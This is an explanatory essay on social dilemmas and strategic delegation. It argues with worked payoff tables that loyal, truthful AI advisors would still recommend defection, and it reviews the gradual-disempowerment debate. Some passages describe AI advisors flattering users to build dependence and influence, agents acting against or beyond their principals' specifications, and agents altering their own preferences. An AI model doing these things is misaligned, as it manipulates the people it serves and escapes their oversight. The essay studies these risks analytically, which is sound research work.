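# Why honest advice to each player in a social dilemma still recommends defection

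## Social dilemmas and what a loyal advisor does in one

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant does better by taking a private gain, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone takes it than if no one does. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, gave this definition and several everyday examples. During a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, a resident who cycles breathes the drivers' exhaust and barely reduces it, so each resident is better off driving, though all would be better off if everyone left their cars at home. Dawes also gave a numerical example of Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", in which herders share a pasture. Suppose ten bulls graze a field and reach 1,000 pounds each, and an eleventh would bring every animal down to 900. Any herder with one bull can then go from owning 1,000 pounds of cattle to 1,800 by adding another, even though this reduces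 the herd's total weight from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

People who face choices like these take advice from lawyers, consultants and, increasingly, AI systems. Good advice normally leaves the person who gets it better off. This is less clear in a social dilemma when everyone has a good advisor, because the choice that is best for each participant leaves them all worse off if they all make it. Deciding how much work and authority to hand over to AI may itself be a social dilemma among competing firms and states.

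### Two firms and four outcomes

Take two firms that sell in the same market. Each can keep people in charge of its decisions, or hand those decisions to AI agents that it has set up to fight hard for market share. Keeping people in charge is the choice to *restrain*, to hold back for the common good. Handing over is the choice to *defect*, to take the private gain. The firms choose once, at the same moment, with no binding contract between them. The payoffs, which come out of a standard economic model of two rival producers, look like this:

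| | Firm B restrains | Firm B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A restrains** | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 64, B gets 112 |
| **Firm A defects** | A gets 112, B gets 64 | A gets 72, B gets 72 |

If both restrain, each gets 100. If A defects while B keeps people in charge, A's agents take business from B, so A gets 112 and B gets 64. If only B defects, the payoffs are reversed. If both defect, their agents compete for the same customers and each firm gets 72. Game theorists call these four payoffs R (reward, 100), T (temptation, 112), S (the sucker's payoff, 64) and P (punishment, 72).

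If firm B restrains, firm A gets 100 by restraining and 112 by defecting, so defecting is worth 12 more. If B defects, A gets 64 by restraining and 72 by defecting, so defecting is worth 8 more. A does not know which B will do, but it does better by defecting either way. B's payoffs mirror A's, so B reasons the same way, and both firms get 72 when they could have had 100.

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the others do. Defecting is A's best response to both restraint and defection, so it is a *dominant choice*, meaning a best response to anything the others might do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is an equilibrium here, because a firm that returned to restraint alone would drop from 72 to 64. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either firm could go from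 100 to 112 by defecting alone.

Game theory usually assumes that the payoffs and the players' rationality are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument for defecting works even if each player knows only its own payoffs.

Knowledge of the rival starts to matter if one of the firms is no longer tempted to defect. Suppose B would get only 95 by defecting alone, perhaps because its customers dislike dealing with machines. B would then prefer to restrain if A did. But if B knows A's payoffs and knows that A is rational, it can work out that A will defect. B's best response is to defect too, for 72 instead of 64, so both firms defect even though only A was tempted to.

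Nor does it help to let one firm go first. If A restrains and B sees it, B still prefers 112 to 100; A can foresee this, and so it defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same reasoning in David Hume, whose two farmers each decline to help with the other's harvest and both lose their corn. Taking turns at defecting would be no improvement on mutual restraint either, since each firm would average 88. (The public outside the game is another matter. A fight between two suppliers may cost each of them 28 and still give their customers lower prices.)

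### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

A game whose payoffs rank T, R, P, S from best to worst is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two accomplices in separate cells, whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. Players have two incentives to defect, which *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* calls "greed" and "fear". Greed is what a player gains by exploiting a partner who shows restraint (T minus R, here 12), and fear is what a player loses by showing restraint when the partner defects (P minus S, here 8). Both terms refer only to differences between payoffs, not to anyone's feelings.

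Removing one of the incentives changes the game. If T falls from 112 to 95, only fear remains, and the firms are in a *stag hunt*. The name comes from Rousseau's example of two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though either can slip away to catch a hare alone. If P falls from 72 to 50 instead, because a fight between two sets of agents ruins both firms, only greed remains. That game is *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers race at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Chicken is a famous metaphor for the nuclear stalemate, as *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* notes, since mutual defection there is the worst outcome of all.

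| Game | Payoffs, best to worst | Best response if the other restrains | Best response if the other defects | Nash equilibria (without randomizing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S | Restrain | Defect | Both restrain, or both defect |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Defect | Restrain | One restrains and the other defects |

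Definitions differ on how many of these three games are social dilemmas. Dawes's definition covers only the prisoner's dilemma, because it is the only one in which a player does better by defecting whatever the others do. *Social dilemma for 30 years* counts all three. Peter Kollock's looser definition, which Weber and Messick quote, requires only that "individual rationality leads to collective irrationality".

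An advisor can recommend a choice in a prisoner's dilemma without any view about the rival, but the right recommendation in a stag hunt or a game of chicken depends on what the rival will do. News about the rival can therefore change the advice in those two games.

### What makes an advisor loyal

Suppose each firm has an advisor. The firm is the advisor's *principal*, the person, firm or state that receives the advice and makes the choice. A *loyal advisor* tells the truth, knows the game and aims only at its own principal's payoff. Few real advisors come close to this, but the idealization sets aside the familiar reasons why advice goes wrong. If two firms with loyal advisors still end up at 72, neither can blame a dishonest or incompetent advisor.

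A truthful advisor cannot tell a lie, even one that would help both firms. If it falsely told each firm that defecting alone would bring only 90, restraint could look like the best response to restraint, and two firms that believed it might well end up with 100 each. Truthfulness here also rules out literally true statements chosen to mislead.

Knowing the game means knowing both firms' options and payoffs, and knowing that the rival has an equally good advisor. This rules out lucky errors, such as recommending restraint because the advisor overlooked the 112. The advisor still cannot see the rival's choice before the rival makes it.

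A loyal advisor serves only the user and does not work, openly or secretly, for the rival, the public, the company that built it, or itself. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models one way an advisor can fail to be loyal. In each round, the user acts on the advice with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Messages that flatter the user or build dependence raise that probability in later rounds, but the effect fades when the messages stop. An advisor rewarded each round for the user's approval must therefore decide whether to build reliance now to gain more influence later.

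The advisor does best by simply answering if its patience is below a certain threshold, and by cultivating reliance if its patience is above it. In Oberman's worked example, the optimal advisor never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. These results come from a deliberately simple model and do not measure how any deployed system behaves. They do show that calling an advisor "loyal" assumes a lot about its incentives, which one extra round of conversation can reverse.

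The common law imposes duties of loyalty on human agents, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers what it would take to extend them to AI. One obstacle is that a principal's instructions can hardly cover every situation in which an agent might act against the principal's interests. The paper concludes that, on some level, "this exercise in translation *is* the AI alignment problem". Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. Anyone who assumes a loyal advisor is therefore assuming that a large part of that problem has already been solved.

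A loyal advisor's principal need not be selfish. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that a loyal AI assistant might obey the law and still violate social norms for its user's benefit. *AI loyalty* (2020) replies that an advanced assistant would take other people into account because its user would. (The paper also keeps some hard ethical limits on the assistant, which goes beyond loyalty as defined here.) The reply fits game theory, in which payoffs measure whatever the player cares about, not just self-interest. People with generous aims can face a prisoner's dilemma too.

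Caring about others can also dissolve a dilemma, as Dawes stressed in distinguishing external payoffs, such as money, from the utilities that guide a choice. Suppose the figures in the running example were only profits, and firm A's owners gave some weight to B's profits. When B restrains, A's defection gains A 12 and costs B 36. When B defects, A's defection gains A 8 and costs B 40. If A's owners valued a dollar of B's profit at more than a third of a dollar of their own, they would restrain in both cases and would no longer face a dilemma. At a weight between a fifth and a third, they would defect only if B restrained, as in the game of chicken.

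The payoffs in the matrix (100, 112, 64 and 72) already include everything each firm cares about, including its concern for the rival and for the public. An advisor that added a further concern on its principal's behalf would be counting the same thing twice or replacing the principal's aims with its own. It has to use the payoffs as given, and defection gives the firm a higher payoff whether the rival cooperates (112 rather than 100) or defects (72 rather than 64).

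### Gradual disempowerment

Much of the interest in the question comes from a worry about *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state by delegating to AI step by step, even if each AI system serves its user faithfully. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) starts from the ways institutions depend on people. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread them. That dependence has kept institutions roughly in line with human interests, to some degree even under autocrats, whose security forces can refuse an order. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to heed them. The nearest precedent in the paper is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue instead of taxes and so can listen less to its citizens.

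The drift can happen without any AI system seizing power or even disobeying. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it can continue while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals", because much of the pressure comes from competition. A country that keeps humans in charge of defence or economic planning may fall behind one that does not, and a company faces similar pressure from its rivals.

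*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same route as "accumulated delegation", in which each decision may be reasonable but together they weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and revise objectives. It counts the result as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so dependence or a temporary handover does not qualify. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage. Before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work drifts away from those values while humans still nominally take part.

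In all three works, the argument for this point rests on incentives and, in part, on historical analogy. None of them measures the decline it describes across a whole society, and Kulveit and colleagues list developing such measures as work still to be done.

The two firms illustrate the worry on a small scale. Each hands over its decisions because it does better that way whatever its rival does, even if neither wants people out of the way. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose include AI delegates that would advocate for people's interests "with high fidelity", which comes close to giving everyone a loyal advisor. Sources disagree about whether that would be enough. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that such delegates would help at the margin but still leave individuals with a collective action problem, while *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*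 argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome.

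## The case that truthful advice to each player recommends defection

If both firms in the example hire loyal advisors, both advisors recommend defection, and firms that follow the advice get 72 each when they could have had 100. The argument has four steps:

1. A loyal advisor recommends whatever gives its principal the most, taking the rival's choice as given. In other words, it reports a best response.
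2. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to restraint and also to defection.
3. The advisor therefore recommends defecting whatever it believes about the rival, and no true statement about the rival changes the recommendation.
4. The rival's advisor reasons the same way, so both principals receive the same advice.

### Why beliefs about the rival drop out

Firm A's advisor will rarely be sure what B is going to do. If B restrains with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 100*p* + 64(1 − *p*) = 64 + 36*p* from restraining and 112*p* + 72(1 − *p*) = 72 + 40*p* from defecting. A therefore expects 8 + 4*p* more from defecting, which is 8 if B is certain to defect, 10 if B is equally likely to do either, and 12 if B is certain to restrain.

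Suppose A's advisor learns that B's board has voted to keep people in charge and will not reconsider. This is good news for A, but it only raises *p* from perhaps a half to nearly 1, and the gain from defecting rises from 10 to nearly 12. A promise from B, without a binding contract, is likewise only evidence about *p*.

Common knowledge does not help either. If the two firms announced publicly that they both prefer 100 to 72, each would learn more about the other's beliefs, but that can affect A's decision only through *p*. Private recommendations from a trusted mediator fail for the same reason, since a firm told to restrain would still gain at least 8 by defecting.

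In the stag hunt, by contrast, T is 95 instead of 112, so the gain from defecting is 8 − 13*p*, which turns negative once *p* passes 8/13, or about 62%. A believable report that B will restrain would change the advice.

The calculation assumes that *p* is the same whether A restrains or defects. This is a natural assumption when the firms choose at the same moment and neither can see the other's choice. It is less obvious if both firms use copies of one AI model, because copies facing mirror-image payoffs will probably give matching advice. A can then predict what advice B will get. Still, A cannot make B restrain by restraining, and an advisor that reports best responses has to take B's choice as given. An advisor could instead give the recommendation it would want both copies to give, which is restraint, but that is a different rule from the one in step 1.

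### What the truth can change

A true statement can change what an advisor recommends by correcting a belief about the payoffs, the rival's choice, or what happens afterwards.

A firm that restrained because it underestimated the 112 payoff would defect once it learned the true figure. The truth could push A the other way only if the game was not really a prisoner's dilemma. For instance, a lawyer might discover that a firm is liable for what its AI agents do, and that this liability reduces the 112 to 95. That would be valuable advice, but it would show that the firms had been in a stag hunt all along. Small corrections make no difference, because T would have to fall by more than 12, or P by more than 8, before restraint became the best response to either of B's moves. B's payoffs matter to A even less than its own, since they only help A predict what B will do.

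As for the rival's choice, A could read B's signed decision in advance and would still defect.

In real life, later consequences are often the best reason for restraint. A firm that defects today may face retaliation or new regulation, or lose control of its own agents. In a single round, though, B has no later move in which to retaliate, and the payoffs of 112 and 72 already include any other lasting effect the firm cares about. Repeated dealings can make restraint the better choice, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the standard results showing this need patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions.

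The advisor could also truthfully tell both firms that they will each get 72 if both defect and 100 if both cooperate. Both might agree, but A cannot choose between 72 and 100, because it controls only its own decision. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes the security dilemma between states as a situation in which each has an incentive to arm whatever the others do, all would gain from mutual restraint, and no higher authority can enforce an agreement. Even if a government in that position fully understands the problem, advice to arm can still be sound.

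*Institutional AI* (2026) expresses the gap between individual and collective interest in general notation. The social optimum is the set of choices with the highest total payoff, here mutual restraint, with a total of 200. The Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, with a total of 144. The paper defines Δu as a player's gain from being the only one to depart from the optimum, here 112 − 100 = 12. Because Δu is positive, the optimum cannot be an equilibrium.

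The paper says that optimum and equilibrium "systematically diverge" in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. This is too strong if stag hunts count as mixed-motive games, because in a stag hunt with T at 95, Δu is −5 and mutual restraint is an equilibrium. A positive Δu is also not enough to show that truth cannot help. In the game of chicken, where P is 50, Δu is again 12, yet an advisor that expects B to defect will tell A to restrain. The dominance argument also needs P to be higher than S, so that A does better by defecting even if B defects.

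### Two confused firms take advice

So far the firms have understood the game. Suppose instead that neither has an advisor and that each, out of confusion, restrains 30% of the time, independently of the other. (The 30% is an assumption, not a measurement.) Firm A's average payoff is then:

| Outcome | Probability | A's payoff | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 100 | 9.00 |
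| Only A restrains | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 64 | 13.44 |
| Only A defects | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 112 | 23.52 |
| Both defect | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 72 | 35.28 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **81.24** |

B's average is also 81.24, or about 81.2.

Now suppose A hires a loyal advisor and always defects, while B is still confused and restrains only 30% of the time. A gets 112 when B restrains and 72 when B defects, for an average of 33.6 + 50.4 = 84, which is 2.8 more than before. B gets 64 when it restrains and 72 when it defects, for an average of 19.2 + 50.4 = 69.6, which is over 11 less than before.

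B then hires its own advisor, which correctly tells B that it loses money whenever it holds back. B starts to defect every time, which raises its payoff from 69.6 to 72 and lowers A's from 84 to 72. Each firm gained by taking the advice, given what its rival was doing at the time, but both now earn about 9 less than when neither understood the game.

| | Firm B has no advisor | Firm B has an advisor |
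|---|---|---|
| **Firm A has no advisor** | A gets 81.2, B gets 81.2 | A gets 69.6, B gets 84 |
| **Firm A has an advisor** | A gets 84, B gets 69.6 | A gets 72, B gets 72 |

This table is a prisoner's dilemma too. Each firm does better by hiring an advisor whether or not the other has one, though both would do better if neither hired one. A loyal advisor could explain this to its client and still truthfully recommend that the client keep paying, as long as the fee is below 2.4.

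Confused firms do not always earn more than well-advised ones, however. In this example, a firm that restrains alone still earns 64, so its mistake costs it fairly little and gives its rival a lot. If it earned nothing, two confused firms would average only 67.8, and advice would raise them both to 72. More generally, a small amount of confusion helps both firms if T + S is greater than 2P, as it is in the original example (176 against 144). So truthful advice in a prisoner's dilemma can hurt everyone who takes it, but it does not always do so. When both firms follow it, they always earn P rather than R.

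### Aligned with each user, harmful together

*Governing AI Agents* makes a similar point about *single-single alignment*, which means getting one AI system to serve one user faithfully. It warns that this approach considers only one actor's interests and leaves out the costs that an AI agent may impose on third parties. A loyal advisor gives those costs no weight unless the person it advises does.

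*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more broadly that a system may perfectly match a specification of good individual behaviour and still take part in harmful collective dynamics, even if nobody misuses it. The paper proposes that researchers ask not only what people want but also which arrangements can last when people and AI systems keep adapting to one another.

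*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats harms of this kind as familiar from human markets, citing the tragedy of the commons and tacit collusion. The main difference it sees with AI agents is that what an agent does when running can differ from what its principal specified, so the agent may start a harmful contest without its principal's knowledge. That risk is real, but removing it would not help the two firms, which end up at 72 even though both agents do just what their principals would want.

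Experiments have not yet shown that well-aligned AI agents behave badly together. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites several studies in which groups of AI agents behaved badly, but concedes that the studies define alignment differently and that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Flaws in individual agents might therefore explain some of the results. The dominance argument avoids this problem by assuming perfect loyalty, but it applies only where the payoffs rank T > R > P > S, which depends more on firms and states than on AI.

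### Would a loyal AI for everyone be enough?

The best-known dispute on this point is about gradual disempowerment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the online discussion of the paper. He argued that if AI systems were wise and each faithfully served one person, people would ask them where different ways of running a company or a government would lead, and would do something else if the answer was total human disempowerment. He added that problems that require coordination might be an exception.

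That is a large exception, because it covers the two firms. Suppose A's owners ask their AI what happens if both firms hand over their decisions. The AI truthfully tells them that each firm will get 72, so they decide to keep people in charge. If B hands over anyway, A gets 64, which is less than the 72 it would have got by handing over too.

A warning is more useful when people can avoid the harm by themselves. If a company's managers propose a charter that would put an AI in permanent control, the shareholders can ask their own AIs about it and vote no. They need nobody else's cooperation, as long as refusing does not weaken the company against its rivals.

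Greenblatt also made a stronger claim, that people who look after their own power, without coordinating with anyone, will mostly keep it. If this is right, the payoffs in the two-firm example are wrong. Suppose the 112 and the 72 left out how much A's owners mind losing control, and that they would give up 15 to keep it. Handing over is then worth only 97 if B restrains and 57 if B does not. Restraint brings 100 or 64, so it is now dominant and a loyal advisor will recommend it. On this view there was never a dilemma, at least for the people at the top. Greenblatt did not claim that everyone would keep their share of power, and he worried about a few people using AI to seize far more of it.

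Another participant in the discussion answered with a model of two teams, each made up of people and AI, in which only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. One team tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other asks for the same thing, on condition that its people stay in charge. The participant predicted that the first team would survive, but with its people no longer in power. Greenblatt replied that the cautious team's AI could compete just as hard while leaving its people to decide how the resources would eventually be used. He thought caution might delay the team at the start but would not handicap it permanently.

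Much of the disagreement is therefore about S, the payoff to a firm that keeps people in charge when its rival does not. If Greenblatt is right, S stays close to what the firm would have earned by handing over control, and a modest desire for control is enough to make restraint the best choice. If competition is as harsh as in the two-team model, S could be far lower. If S is 40 and the owners would give up 15 to keep control, they do better by handing over control when their rival does (57 against 40) and by restraining when it restrains (100 against 97), which makes the game a stag hunt.

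Jan Kulveit, the disempowerment paper's first author, addresses the proposal in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He asks whether companies and states will have AI representatives too. If not, someone has to explain why only individuals would get them. If so, richer principals can pay for more powerful ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces other humans and can sometimes outsmart them. Kulveit expects a person with a cheap AI model would lose to a company running a better model at full strength. He calls this a bet, and says his group had to cut its experiments on bargaining between AIs to almost nothing for lack of money.

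Unequal power and social dilemmas are separate problems. Unequal power can hurt the weaker side even in a game where nobody is tempted to defect, and two firms with equally good advisors still end up at 72. Kulveit's other argument is closer to the dilemma. He argues that even if companies' AIs were no smarter than those of individuals, companies could design theirs to share information and work together, while AIs that serve millions of people with different goals might struggle to coordinate.

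The example of the confused firms fits Kulveit's conclusion that personal representatives would help at the margin without solving the problem. Once A has an advisor, B can raise its payoff from 69.6 to 72 by getting one too, but B had 81.2 before either firm took advice. Kulveit looks instead to something like a state that is itself aligned with empowering its citizens. *Institutional AI* also argues for institutions that change the payoffs. If a regulator fined each firm 13 for handing over its decisions, defecting would bring a firm 99 if the other showed restraint and 59 if the other defected, while restraint would bring 100 or 64. The same loyal advisors would then recommend restraint to both.

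*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic of the paper, rejects a different assumption, that the players choose once and cannot enforce agreements. It points out that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If alignment were solved, those people would have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them of a coming catastrophe. The critic calls their situation "very likely an iterated prisoners dilemma", in which cooperation can be stable, and adds that governments can regulate companies. Without deriving the figure from a model, the critic guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Having few players may well make a deal easier to reach, but the assistants' warnings would not enforce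 it.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks Greenblatt raised a good objection and is not certain who is right. He thinks much depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If it is hard, he writes, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open", as two well-advised firms do when they end up at 72. He would most like to know whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Smarter advisors don't change the problem in the single-round game, because the gain from defecting is 8 + 4*p* however clever they are. They could help only by changing the game, for instance by drafting an agreement that each side can check and enforce. Duvenaud imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might also race to commit themselves first, or the less sophisticated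 ones might turn down a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually leave their side with no power.

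## Why a loyal advisor may recommend appointing an aggressive agent

AI diplomats that race to commit themselves first, as Duvenaud imagines, would be using an old bargaining tactic. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain power over an opponent by giving up some freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows this, the buyer's claim that he will go no higher is not convincing, because he would still gain by paying $17,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 he would then pay $22,000 in all, so he would walk away, and the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

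An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. A board of directors might authorize its agent to pay at most $16,000 and then not meet again for several months, so the agent cannot offer more even if he wants to. A principal can also hire someone whose incentives differ from his own. Schelling's example is a motor insurer, whose threat to go to court is more believable than a private driver's because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

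*Strategic delegation* means appointing an agent whose aims differ from one's own in order to change how rivals respond. A loyal advisor can recommend it when the principal will do better with such an agent.

### Where 100, 112, 64 and 72 come from

Economists applied this idea to competing firms, beginning with John Vickers in 1985. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) developed it further, as did Steven Sklivas the same year. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the owners first decide simultaneously how to reward their managers. The managers then learn both contracts and decide how much to sell.

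The payoffs in the two-firm example come from a model of this kind. Each firm's profit is its quantity times the profit per unit, which is 30 minus the two firms' total quantity.

If firm A sells *a* units and firm B sells *b*, A's profit is *a*(30 − *a* − *b*). A manager who cares only about profit does best by selling (30 − *b*)/2. If both managers care only about profit, each sells 10 units, the profit per unit is 30 − 20 = 10, and each firm earns 100.

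Now suppose A's owner rewards the manager for sales, as if each unit were worth 6 more than it is. A's manager now maximizes *a*(36 − *a* − *b*) and sells (36 − *b*)/2, which is 3 more than before for any given *b*. B's manager knows this and still wants only profit, so B sells (30 − *a*)/2. Both conditions hold when A sells 14 and B sells 8. If both owners reward sales this way, each firm sells 12.

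| Who rewards sales | A sells | B sells | Profit per unit | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Only A's owner | 14 | 8 | 8 | 112 | 64 |
| Both owners | 12 | 12 | 6 | 72 | 72 |

In this model, an owner shows restraint by leaving decisions with people who want profit, and defects by handing them to agents who want sales. The appointment is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, and a loyal advisor recommends the aggressive agent to each owner. *Strategic delegation in experimental duopolies with endogenous incentive contracts* explains that an owner gains an advantage only if rival owners do not delegate, and typically they all do.

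A's gain comes entirely from B cutting its sales from 10 to 8. If B had kept selling 10, A's sales-minded manager would have sold 13, the profit per unit would have been 7, and A would have earned only 91. Taking B's sales as given, the manager sells more than would maximize the owner's profit.

The reward need not make the manager more expensive, since the owner can lower the fixed part of the salary to compensate. Fershtman and Judd's owners pay for a mixture of profit and sales revenue, which has the same effect as a bonus per unit. If a unit costs 10 to make, a manager whose pay depends 40% on profit and 60% on revenue takes account of only 4 of that 10, as if each unit were worth 6 more. Their formulas give a bonus of 6 in equilibrium, and profits of 100 without the incentives and 72 with them. (An owner whose rival offered no bonus would do very slightly better with one of 7.5, which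 would bring 112.5.)

The distortion eventually shrinks as the number of firms grows, and Fershtman and Judd prove that managers become pure profit maximizers as that number approaches infinity. But with three firms in this market, the equilibrium bonus is still 6, which cuts each firm's profit from about 56 to 27.

The benefit of appointing an aggressive agent also depends on the order of moves. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) finds that when managers commit to quantities one after another, delegation helps the firms that commit late and hurts those that commit early. Suppose A's manager moves first in the two-firm market. If neither owner offers a bonus, A sells 15 and earns 112.5, while B earns about 56. With the best contracts for each owner, B's manager gets a bonus of 10 per unit and will produce more than a profit-minded manager would, whatever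 quantity A chooses. A's manager foresees this and sells only 10. A then earns 50 and B earns 75, so B's aggressive agent more than offsets the disadvantage of moving second.

### What happens if the contracts are secret

Schelling warned that a commitment is "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. For example, if A's owner rewards sales but B's manager does not know this, B's manager expects A to sell 10 and so sells 10 too. A's manager sells 13, and A's owner gets 91 instead of 100.

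Owners also won't both keep aggressive agents if they can change contracts in secret. Suppose each firm expects the other to sell 12. An owner who secretly told the manager to care only about profit would sell 9 and earn 81, instead of selling 12 and earning 72. The other owner has the same incentive, so both return to profit-minded managers and earn 100 each. Secrecy helps the two firms here. Honest, verified reports on each other's agents would lower their profits from 100 to 72 each, because both owners would appoint aggressive agents again.

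Katz (1991) found in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts cannot commit an agent, as far as the Nash equilibrium outcomes go, if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, such as getting the agent to work hard, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz added that these conditions typically fail. When they do, a contract that an owner writes only to motivate an agent or to share risk can also commit the agent. For instance, a rival who knows that sales staff in an industry will not work without commission can expect them to sell hard, even without seeing their contracts.

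Showing the contract once is not enough if the owner can revise it later. Once B has cut back to 8, A's owner would like to tell the manager to sell 11, which would bring in 121 instead of 112. If B's manager suspects this, B has less reason to cut back. Schelling saw a similar weakness in the house buyer's bet, because the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer.

Two visible commitments can also conflict. If a buyer and seller bargain by post, the buyer may sign a binding offer of $16,000 while the seller's binding demand for $19,000 is already on its way. Neither can then back down, so they lose a sale that would have suited both.

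B can also defend itself by appointing an agent that does not react at all. If B's owner orders the manager to sell exactly 10 whatever happens, A gains nothing from an aggressive agent and does best by selling 10 as well. Fershtman and Judd point out that when demand and costs are certain, two such orders also form an equilibrium, which the owners prefer. They set it aside because real owners are uncertain about demand and want managers to respond to it. An AI agent might follow far more detailed instructions than a manager's contract could hold, with a fixed quantity for each state of the market, which would reduce the disadvantage of unresponsive agents. Their model suggests this possibility, but they wrote long before anyone could test it with AI.

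### When a gentler agent pays

The advice reverses if rivals match an agent's behaviour instead of yielding to it. In Fershtman and Judd's second model, firms sell products that are similar but not identical, and managers set prices instead of quantities. When one firm raises its price, its rival can raise its own too.

Suppose each firm sells 12 units, minus its own profit per unit, plus four-fifths of its rival's profit per unit. Profit-minded managers each charge 10 above cost, sell 10 units and earn 100. Now let A's owner penalize sales, by charging the manager 4.2 for each unit sold. A's manager raises the profit per unit to 12.5, and B's manager follows part of the way, to 11. The payoffs, rounded to whole numbers, are:

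| | B's manager wants profit | B's manager is gentler |
|---|---|---|
| **A's manager wants profit** | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 121, B gets 104 |
| **A's manager is gentler** | A gets 104, B gets 121 | A gets 126, B gets 126 |

A gentler manager is now the dominant choice, so loyal advisors would recommend one to each owner. When both owners follow that advice, both firms gain at their customers' expense. In the quantity model, customers gain from delegation because the firms sell 24 units in total instead of 20.

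Visible contracts can support cooperation even when firms choose quantities. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied this possibility in *Observable Contracts*. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes their result as a partial "folk theorem" for games played once through delegates. A folk theorem shows that many outcomes, including cooperative ones, can be equilibria.

In the two-firm market, the firms would together earn the most if each sold 7.5 units, earning 112.5 each. Suppose both owners publicly promise their managers a bonus only if the firm earns at least 112.5. Both managers can then sell 7.5 and collect it. If A's owner appoints a sales-minded manager instead, B's manager may respond by selling 18, since the bonus is already lost and selling so much gives up nothing. A's manager then does best by selling 9, which leaves A with only 27. A's owner therefore has good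 reason to keep the original contract.

This cooperation is fragile, because B's manager also gains nothing by selling 18 and might choose a quantity that makes A's move profitable. Rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits could also be illegal, Fershtman and Judd note, because it so clearly helps firms to collude. Still, an agent whose behaviour is fixed in advance need not be aggressive. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that delegating to constrained agents raised cooperation in experiments with group funds.

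### Can rivals see what an AI agent is for?

An AI agent's instructions are usually private, and its owner can rewrite them in seconds. A firm could show its rival one set of instructions and run another. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) adds that people might try to reprogram an agent's preferences during a game, and that an agent might change its own preferences to serve its original goal better. Either change would undermine a commitment unless the rival could rule it out. Letting agents read each other's code might remove much of this doubt, but most commercial agents today look more like Katz's secret contracts.

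If instructions are secret, there is little point in giving a loyal agent the wrong aims. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) proves a general version of this for people who describe what they want to an automated agent. With the rivals' agents held fixed, the most a person can gain by misdescribing their aims is the difference between the best result any description could produce and the result of an honest one. An honest description is therefore best exactly when the agent already makes the best choice it can for the person, which is what Dube means by loyalty. In the two-firm market, a loyal agent given the truth sells 10 against a rival selling 10. Telling it that each unit is worth 6 more than it is would cost the owner 9.

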